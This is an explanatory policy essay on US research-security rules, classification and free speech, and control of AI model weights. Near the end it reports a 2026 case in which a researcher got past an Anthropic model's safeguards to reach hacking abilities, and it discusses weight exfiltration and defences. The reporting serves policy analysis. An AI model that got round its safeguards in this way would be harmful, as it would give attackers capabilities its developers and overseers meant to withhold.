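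*Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026) explains that liability for omissions has shifted towards individual researchers because applicants personally attest to what they disclose. Agencies can also stop paying without accusing anyone of a crime. In April 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that foreign funding had not been fully disclosed (Ross, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, 2026).

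The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a ban on "malign foreign talent recruitment programs". To count as malign, a programme must offer money or other benefits in return for something improper, such as passing on unpublished data without permission, recruiting other scientists or hiding the arrangement from an employer. Its sponsor must also be in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or appear on a Pentagon list. A paid lecture in Beijing would not normally count, but Charles Lieber's Thousand Talents contract would be hard to defend under this rule.

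A university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money is supposed to certify that it runs a security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel and export controls. AAU reports that agencies had still not put this requirement into effect in February 2026. Training requirements took effect sooner, and lead researchers applying to NSF must have completed a course within the previous twelve months.

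Several agencies also assess the security risk of individual proposals. The Energy Department does so before and after making an award, and NSF began a pilot with quantum research. The Pentagon has the most detailed public rules.

### One AI proposal under the Pentagon's matrix

The current version of those rules is a decision matrix from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Reviewers check the lead researchers for foreign talent programmes, funding and patents, and for ties to organisations on 13 government lists. They look back five years for most ties. Each tie leads to refusal, mitigation or no action.

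Suppose a professor asks the Navy to fund a study of why larger language models are better at finding flaws in software. She intends to publish all her results. The table shows how reviewers would treat various ties she might have.

| The professor's tie | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A recent paper with someone at a Chinese university on none of the lists | No action | A foreign co-author is not a risk factor by itself |
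| A 2023 paper with someone now at Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Mitigation | The university is on a list |
| A Chinese government grant that ended in 2024 | Mitigation | The money came from a country of concern within five years |
| A patent on US-funded work, filed in China before the United States | Mitigation | The order of filing counts as a risk |
| A malign talent contract that ended in 2023 | Mitigation | She took part within five years |
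| The same contract, still running | Refusal | The law bars the award |
| Joint experiments with Shanghai Jiao Tong in the proposal | Refusal, unless an official grants a waiver | The university is on a list |
| A plan to train the models on Huawei's chips | Refusal | The ban covers equipment from listed organisations |

The Navy can fund the researcher if she drops the joint experiments, the talent contract and the chips. Programme staff decide on mitigation case by case, and might ask her to report her foreign ties more often or give up an outside post. Under the matrix, co-authorship alone is not enough reason to refuse a proposal.

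Reviewers check the lists as they stand on the day of the review. A paper that raised no concern in 2023 can therefore require mitigation in 2026 if a co-author's university was added to a list in the meantime.

Unlike under the deemed-export rule, neither her nationality nor her students' nationality matters. A Chinese doctoral student in her laboratory is unlikely to count as a lead researcher, and having studied at a listed university does not count as an affiliation. The matrix is closer to Japan's test of foreign influence than to the American export rules.

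The meaning of "equipment" is less clear in AI. The term plainly covers a Huawei chip, but the matrix does not define it, so it might also cover an open-weight model from a listed Chinese company. If the professor wanted to test such a model, a cautious university might tell her to choose another one.

### The January memorandum and the Section 1286 list

A Pentagon memorandum of 7 January 2026 made the ban on listed partners much broader by extending it to Chinese military companies, which the department names under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The memorandum also created a shared repository of risk reviews and called for automated vetting, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Officials will make more annual spot checks and assess cases that congressional committees raise.

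The most important list for universities comes from Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act. It names foreign institutions that the Department of War considers likely to help misappropriate American research. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, released in July 2026, has about 130 entries, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian.

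Many of the institutions on this list are military academies that few American computer scientists would work with, but others are among China's leading research universities, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and the University of Science and Technology of China. Tsinghua University's only entry is a centre for security policy, and Peking University and Zhejiang University are not listed, so this list leaves out a large part of Chinese academic AI.

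### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American institutions to review all their academic, financial and research ties with Section 1286 institutions and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes (cultural centres funded by the Chinese government). The 30 institutions had to report within two weeks to remain eligible for future federal research funding.

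*Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026) cites a US official who told the Associated Press that the 30 included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins. MeriTalk also names much smaller research institutions, such as Drake and Bryant. The Pentagon did not explain its choice, according to Physics World, but the House committee on China says many of the 30 had featured in its investigations.

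On 19 October the department announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", an average of fewer than three per university. Some were precautionary and involved organisations not on the list. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) described the result as the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities of concern, which goes further than the department's wording. The total could include student exchanges or unused agreements, so it is a poor measure of how much joint research stopped.

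The precautionary terminations suggest that universities cut more than the rules required. The department encouraged this by praising seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for going beyond minimum compliance.

### Congress and the National Science Foundation

The House committee, under its chairman John Moolenaar, had pressed for such measures for years. In September 2025 it reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved partners at Chinese institutions. More than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry.

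The work was generally legal, and some Pentagon officials had argued that research should stay open if it was neither controlled nor classified. The number of papers does not measure what China gained, since anyone there could have read them without helping to write them. The figures support the committee's narrower complaint that the US military was funding work with institutions that also serve the Chinese military.

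The House included the SAFE Research Act in its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The act would have barred every federal research agency from funding scientists who collaborated with "foreign adversaries", and penalised scientists for such collaborations from the previous five years. Taking part in a conference could have counted as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). Negotiators dropped the act in December 2025 after universities and the American Physical Society objected, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported.

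Moolenaar introduced a narrower bill in May 2026, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. It would extend the Pentagon's approach to all federal research funding. A draft dated 13 May counts co-authorship and data sharing as collaboration when they are part of a federally funded project, but does not cover earlier work. Agencies could grant waivers if they notified Congress within 30 days.

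On 8 July 2026, without waiting for Congress, NSF, the main federal funder of academic computer science, announced that it would stop funding research with organisations on federal restricted lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 such lists. Lead researchers could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its money during an NSF award, even for unrelated work. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that universities could face fraud claims for recklessly certifying compliance, as well as for lying about it.

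A new policy at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) would ban most collaborations with Chinese scientists, abandoning the agency's earlier effort to weigh the risks and benefits of each one. The policy covers nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a *Science* article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. NSF plans to introduce it in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but must take public comments first, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

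The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 could carry further conditions. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the matching spending bill, still cites the authorisation bill by its Senate number, S. 4784. If negotiators leave the SIRA Act out, Moolenaar would need Congress to pass it separately.

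### Why the results remain fundamental research

None of these conditions changes the legal status of what researchers discover. The Pentagon's matrix uses the definition of fundamental research in NSDD-189, which does not depend on who does the work. A university also keeps its exclusion under the EAR if it obeys a government bar on certain partners but can still publish freely. The professor's former partners in Shanghai can read her findings as soon as she posts a preprint.

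When funding conditions restrict a professor's collaborations, her partners lose access to her drafts, failed experiments and conversations. Such conditions are therefore better suited than export licences to limiting the spread of tacit knowledge, which the Corson panel thought the more serious risk. But they also stop the professor from learning what her partners know.

NSDD-189 requires such restrictions to have a basis in statute. Congress has provided one for the Section 1286 list, but for the broader set of lists the Pentagon relies on its own memoranda, including one implementing NSPM-33. A university could argue that relying on memoranda breaches the directive. The Pentagon could answer that declining to fund research does not restrict it. That answer is less convincing when officials threaten a university's funding over ties unconnected to any grant, as they did in August.

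Funding conditions do little to constrain frontier AI companies, which pay for most of their own research. They apply mainly to university scientists, who would have published their results anyway, and do not cover the unpublished training recipes that a foreign competitor would most want.

### What universities object to

Universities support some conditions. APLU and AAU, which represent most of the large research universities, supported renewing the Pentagon's narrower restrictions from fiscal 2025. They object to later proposals mainly because these duplicate existing measures. AAU's summary of those measures fills eleven pages, and the associations pointed out in 2025 that agencies were laying off staff who handled research security. Common forms and a shared training course have removed some of the overlap. Moolenaar wants a single standard for all agencies, and his bill would have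 the White House science office write common definitions. But the draft does not repeal any existing requirement, so universities would have to follow both the old requirements and the new ones.

The lists have also drawn complaints. UCSF, the University of California's San Francisco campus, points out that they come from different laws with different purposes. One exists to block goods made with forced labour, so being on it is little indication of whether a laboratory will misuse a paper on machine learning. The Section 1286 list gives no reasons for its entries, and some are ambiguous. For example, it names the "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates", followed by ten institutes and centres. The academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, a major centre for AI, is not among the ten, and a university lawyer could reasonably conclude that the entry covers it or that it doesn't.

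Steptoe also notes that NSF has not defined "research collaboration". An AI professor might therefore not know whether she may accept a bug fix for her public code from a student in Shanghai. A published list is still easier to follow than an official's private judgement of risk, but only if universities can tell who is on it and which dealings with those listed are prohibited.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told the Associated Press that the audits implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped develop the first Section 1286 list, and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that the government would now hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list.

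Universities also fear losing partners who have knowledge they lack. In their 2025 letter, which AIP quotes, AAU and APLU argued that reviewing each project separately let researchers see where China and other countries "are already leapfrogging the United States". Jeremy Ison of the Energy Department told the House committee that the goal was to make collaboration transparent and accountable, not to close off American scientists. That goal fits the matrix's middle category fairly well, since mitigation lets a project go ahead once officials know about the ties. It is a weaker defence of an outright ban, because a professor who discloses everything about a partner can still lose the grant.

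## Classification, prepublication review and free speech

Export rules and funding conditions leave most American researchers free to publish. Since 1946, however, the government has had the power to forbid publication of nuclear weapons knowledge, whoever produces it. Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, consider in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) whether Congress could treat AI research the same way. They call classification a sound policy but expect the Constitution to make it difficult.

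### What the government can already make secret

Ordinary classification rests on executive orders. An official decides that disclosing certain information would damage national security and marks it confidential, secret or top secret. This power does not normally extend to private research. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes President Carter's 1978 order, under which officials could classify non-government research only if it drew on classified material or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. President Obama's 2009 order has a similar limit. The Pentagon can therefore classify a training method that it paid a contractor to develop, but not one that a company developed with its own money. NSDD-189 makes classification the government's main means of controlling federally funded fundamental research.

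The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to generate energy. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it, until the government declassifies it. According to a *Science* article that the committee quotes, the Atomic Energy Commission, which first ran the system, once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

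Anyone who shares Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they intend that result. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) described the 1946 Atomic Energy Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes that had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

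The Energy Department has applied the law with some flexibility. Research on new ways to separate isotopes, a step in enriching uranium, may stay unclassified until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities. An AI law could use a similar threshold, but it would be harder to apply because tests on small models may not show whether a training method is valuable on large ones.

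The third device is the patent secrecy order, which Congress extended to peacetime in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defence agency thinks that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The Patent Office can point out that the invention is already public, but it cannot overrule the agency. Between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time during the 1960s and most of the 1970s. The committee found that, by 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation but had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945.

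A Navy lawyer explained the reasoning for patent secrecy orders to Congress in 1950 with the example of a paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with little loss of speed. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time, whereas they could learn everything from a patent application. The same is true of many AI training recipes, which are hard to work out from the finished model. But a secrecy order affects an AI company only if it applies for a patent, and the company can instead keep its recipe as a trade secret or publish it.

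The table shows how the three kinds of law would apply to an unpublished training method from an American contractor or company, and to a training method that a foreign laboratory has put online.

| Who developed the method | Ordinary classification | Patent secrecy order | An AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon contractor, on a government project | Possible | Possible if someone applies for a US patent | Secret from the start |
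| A company, with its own money | Not normally possible | Possible if the company applies for a US patent | Secret from the start |
| A laboratory in Abu Dhabi, which has posted it online | Not normally possible | Of little use, since the method is public | Americans might break the law by repeating it |

### The fission papers

Physicists began to keep nuclear results secret before any government required it. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and others soon saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Many physicists resisted secrecy at first, because their work had always depended on the free exchange of results. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, withheld a paper in February 1940. In April, American scientists agreed among themselves not to publish work that might help Germany.

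The most important paper that scientists in the United States held back was probably a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Many reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them, and the measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy probably helped to leave their mistake uncorrected, though it did not cause it. Quist, quoted by Mark and Scher, suggests that the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

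The halt in publication also revealed information. Early in 1942, a young Soviet physicist named Georgy Flyorov learned that a referee had advised against giving him a prize because foreign scientists showed no interest in his discovery about uranium. He searched the American and British journals and found that they had stopped publishing on fission and that the leading nuclear physicists no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. The Soviet project had a scientific leader by October. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work, so Flyorov's letter was only one of the causes.

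The agreement suited an unusual situation. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the physicists feared a common enemy, and none of them had a product to sell. The agreement also only had to last until the Manhattan Project imposed government secrecy in August 1942.

### The cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptographers faced a similar choice in peacetime. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the ideas behind modern encryption, including a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, considered the technique classified, although it accepted that they had invented it without secret material.

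According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote in July 1977 to the IEEE, which had published Hellman's papers, warning that such articles might break the arms-export laws. A Senate inquiry found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but advised against letting Hellman's students present their work at a conference that October. Hellman gave the talk while two of the students stood beside him on stage.

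The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted looser controls. He settled for voluntary review, which the agency worked out with a study group convened by the American Council on Education. From about 1981, cryptographers could send papers to the NSA before publishing them.

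Review let the agency see new work early without threatening researchers with prosecution, but it came too late for the most important ideas. *Scientific American* had described RSA, an MIT encryption method that later secured most encrypted internet traffic, in August 1977, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report. Review was also frustrating for researchers. The House Committee on Government Operations summed up the agency's usual message to them as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why."

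The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography grew so rapidly. When the dispute began, governments bought most encryption equipment. As businesses connected their computers, they needed strong encryption too, and researchers had many more reasons to publish than to hold back. Academic AI research is already in commercial demand, so a purely voluntary system would probably last no longer.

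The NSA had more success in shaping national standards. Banks widely used the Data Encryption Standard, and the NSA had pressed IBM to shorten its key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made the encryption easier to break. They compromised on 56 bits. The agency also screened grant proposals to the National Science Foundation, but approved the one that led to RSA's funding. According to the NSA history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewers of AI proposals would have the same trouble, because a general study of how models learn may unexpectedly lead to a valuable training method.

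Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he feared, so the damage was smaller. He had also come to share Hellman's worry that private computers were poorly protected. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how soon the new systems could protect companies' and the government's information.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

Compulsory prepublication review would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before publication. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to prevent *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication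 would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Lawyers commonly treat his words as the test, although they come from a separate opinion.

The case also showed why judges should examine claims of danger closely. Government lawyers brought an appeals judge an intercepted North Vietnamese message and said that publishing it would lead to American deaths. A *Post* reporter recognised the text and found it in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had already published.

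The main case in which a judge found such a danger concerned the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, though it did not claim that Morland had seen classified documents. It also argued that assembling scattered public facts could create a secret.

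Judge Robert Warren agreed and blocked the article in March 1979. It contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he noted that Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant facts. He compared publication to revealing troop movements in wartime. The same reasoning could apply to a training recipe built from published techniques.

The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether Warren was right. Under a settlement in September 1980, the parties released about 95% of the secret court papers, and the magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000. Floyd Abrams, a prominent press lawyer, told Congress that it was unconstitutional to restrain information merely because it belonged to a restricted category. In his view, the government must prove harm in each case. If he is right, part of the Atomic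 Energy Act is invalid, and a similar law for AI would be too.

### When code counts as speech

The encryption cases dealt with computer code, which both explains an idea and makes a machine do something. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper describing it, and he sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts the courts' decisions.

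A district court held that both the paper and the source code were protected speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed about the source code, reasoning that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly left open whether compiled object code was speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the court could rule again. Other courts still cite the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, but it has no legal force.

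In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling is binding on federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. In 2001 the Second Circuit also treated a program that unlocked DVDs as protected speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it.

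The law professor Orin Kerr thought the reasoning in *Junger* would also apply to things that are not speech. He pointed out that taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that does not make selling padlocks a form of speech.

### Could Congress classify AI research?

Mark and Scher draw on these cases for an argument with four main premises:

1. The First Amendment probably protects AI research papers and training algorithms.
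2. It probably does not protect model weights.
3. No agency has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to pass a new law.
4. Enforcing that law against publication would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

If they are right, the government could restrict the release of a model much more easily than a paper on how to train one.

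The case for protecting papers is strong. Even Rozenshtein, who is sceptical of claims that code is speech, treats academic research and human-readable source code as protected. Code has a weaker claim to protection than prose. A court could let a laboratory explain a training method but stop it from posting the program that carries it out, much as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program. Mark and Scher accept that commercial research may get less protection than academic work.

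Some writers compare model weights to object code. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and the numbers serve mainly to instruct a machine. These writers are wrong that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, since the judges left the question open. Rozenshtein avoids that mistake and also concludes that the First Amendment does not generally protect weights. He allows for exceptions, such as releasing weights as a political protest, or a restriction that stops people from using a model at all.

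Other lawyers and advocates disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that rules for open models may have to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT (2024)). A joint letter led by the center and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, stresses that the technology is a language model. He wants test cases to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and asks who outside the companies could bring them.

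Weights released for study may be the best counterexample. The K2 Team's release includes many unfinished versions of its models so that others can see how training changes a model. Few people would want an unfinished model as a product, and releasing one closely resembles publishing scientific data. Rozenshtein answers that people use weights mainly to run models, which is true of a finished frontier model but less so of these unfinished versions.

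Mark and Scher argue that even if a court decides that weights are speech, a licensing system for releases could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and if the government had to justify each refusal. They also cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. That standard would be easier for the government to meet than the one for stopping a newspaper article.

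The claim that classification needs a new law is convincing for private research. The Supreme Court now expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political importance. The House committee took a similar view of cryptography in 1980, when it found no law that gave the NSA control over private research. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies, and nobody challenged the order before it was repealed, but it asked companies for information and did not forbid them to publish. A new law would also help the government in court. In the *Progressive* case, the government stressed that Congress had authorised the restriction, unlike in the Pentagon Papers case.

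Proving the threat would be harder. Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Even if a court accepted that future models could kill many people, a paper on training methods would be several steps removed from the harm, because someone would still have to obtain the chips, train the model and then misuse it or lose control of it. For most training research, immediacy would therefore be the hardest part of the test to satisfy. Warren's ruling suggests that some judges would accept weaker proof of immediacy when the possible harm is enormous, but it is a weak precedent.

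The government could avoid much of this difficulty through contracts. People who receive security clearances often agree to submit later writings for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. Officials could ask AI engineers who work on classified projects to sign similar agreements. These would not bind professors or start-ups that never signed them, who are the most likely to want to publish.

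## Model weights and access to models

AI developers began withholding weights on security grounds before any government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model that produced unusually fluent text, but released only the smallest of its four versions, with about 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam.

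OpenAI released the other versions in order of size over the next nine months, and meanwhile shared the larger ones with a few groups that studied misuse. When it published the largest in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then anyone could get a similar model. OpenAI's paper contained most of what a competent team needed to build one, and in August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had trained and released a model of the same size using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

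Withholding weights probably delays replication for longer now, because the leading companies publish much less about their training recipes and repeating a frontier model's training costs far more than $50,000.

### One file on known servers

Weights are the easiest part of frontier AI to control. A finished model is a file or set of files, and the company knows which servers hold it and can decide which employees may read it. Copying it also takes time. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 5.6 TB at two bytes per parameter, which takes about 12 hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic from those servers to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes 52 days, and somebody has a good chance of noticing it. Limiting traffic does not prevent someone from leaking a training insight that fits in a sentence.

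Weights are also worth protecting. Someone who steals a training recipe still needs the data, a large cluster and months of training. Someone who steals weights can use the model immediately, with far fewer chips than training requires. The thief can also train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't see how the stolen copy is used. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar reasons in 2025 for controlling weights. It said that model architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, and that a thief can send copies of stolen weights anywhere in the world instantly.

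However, a company can't simply lock the weights away. Its engineers need to work on them, and it has to load them onto many machines, sometimes in several countries, to serve customers.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, rank a company's defences by the kind of attacker they could plausibly stop. Level 1 would stop amateurs, and level 2 would stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 would stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. Level 4 would stop most ordinary operations by the states with the strongest hacking agencies, and level 5 would stop most of those states' top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access them. They expected companies to need government help to reach level 5.

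### The Diffusion Rule

The government's most systematic attempt to control weights was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025. Its new control list entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. K2-Horizon's largest model has 375 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. Even if every parameter had been used for every token, this training would have taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. The entry was therefore aimed at a handful of developers with very large clusters.

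The rule did not cover open-weight models above the threshold, since a licence cannot keep a published file from anyone. It also did not cover closed models above it that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign military could download something better. The boundary for closed models would therefore have moved whenever anyone, including a Chinese company that no American licence could bind, released a stronger open-weight model.

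The rule required a licence to send the weights of the models it covered to any country. It exempted companies based in the United States or one of 18 allies and partners, as long as the weights did not go to a country under an arms embargo. A foreign company could also need an American licence to export its model's weights if it had trained the model on advanced chips made with American technology. BIS wanted companies to store the most advanced American weights abroad only under strict security conditions.

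The rule imposed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this was an advantage because people everywhere could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure locations. Seventeen months later, the government took almost the opposite view.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, subject to the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The licence requirement stayed on the books for a year and a half after officials said they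 would not enforce it.

That ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access to chips removed 4E091. Closed weights are still subject to the EAR because their owners have not published them, but without a list entry they probably fall into EAR99, the catch-all class. If so, an American company could send its best model to a data centre in France without a licence. It would still need a licence to send the model to an embargoed country or to a recipient on the Entity List. The government can also impose a licence requirement on an individual company by letter.

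### How far open models trail

Controls on closed weights protect only the lead that closed models have over open ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that lead as of 3 December 2026. He put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cyber ability, which worries officials most.

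These figures suggest that, with a general lag of three months, 4E091 would have stopped covering a closed model about three months after its release. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of what a model can do for an attacker, and the lag could grow or shrink. But a policy of guarding weights should probably be judged by what defenders can do in three to seven months, such as using the closed model to find and repair flaws before everyone has a model that can exploit them.

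Companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than any the public can use, so their lead, counting those models, is longer than these estimates. An insider who stole the weights of those models would gain correspondingly more.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. DW reports that Fable 5 was widely available to the public, while Anthropic mostly restricted Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Three days later, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any export or transfer of either model. Under its terms, access by a foreign person anywhere in the world counted as a transfer, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

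The document was an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports without issuing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce fairly regularly sends unpublished letters of this kind to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. Commerce had never used one against every foreign national in the world. The government did not publish this letter either, but a US official confirmed to reporters that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

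Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government's concern began with a report from Amazon. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown described the danger as access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that, according to a senior official, Anthropic responded recklessly when the government raised its concerns, which damaged officials' trust in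 the company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick.

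Anthropic also said that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that broadly unlocks what the safeguards block. The company had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist for every developer's models, and it relied on monitoring to catch them. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts.

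Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound minor, and the government never published its evidence. The eventual fix was a single new filter, which fits the company's description of a narrow problem. But it also gives some support to the official's complaint, since a company that could fix the problem with one filter might have offered to before the letter arrived.

Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was challenging that designation in court. Just Security notes that the dispute led some people to suspect that the government was singling Anthropic out.

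### Whether the law allowed it

According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act's examples of such controls include informing a person that a licence is required, so the government had some basis for acting by letter. However, the section covers technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment, and it is doubtful that any such process had identified models like these.

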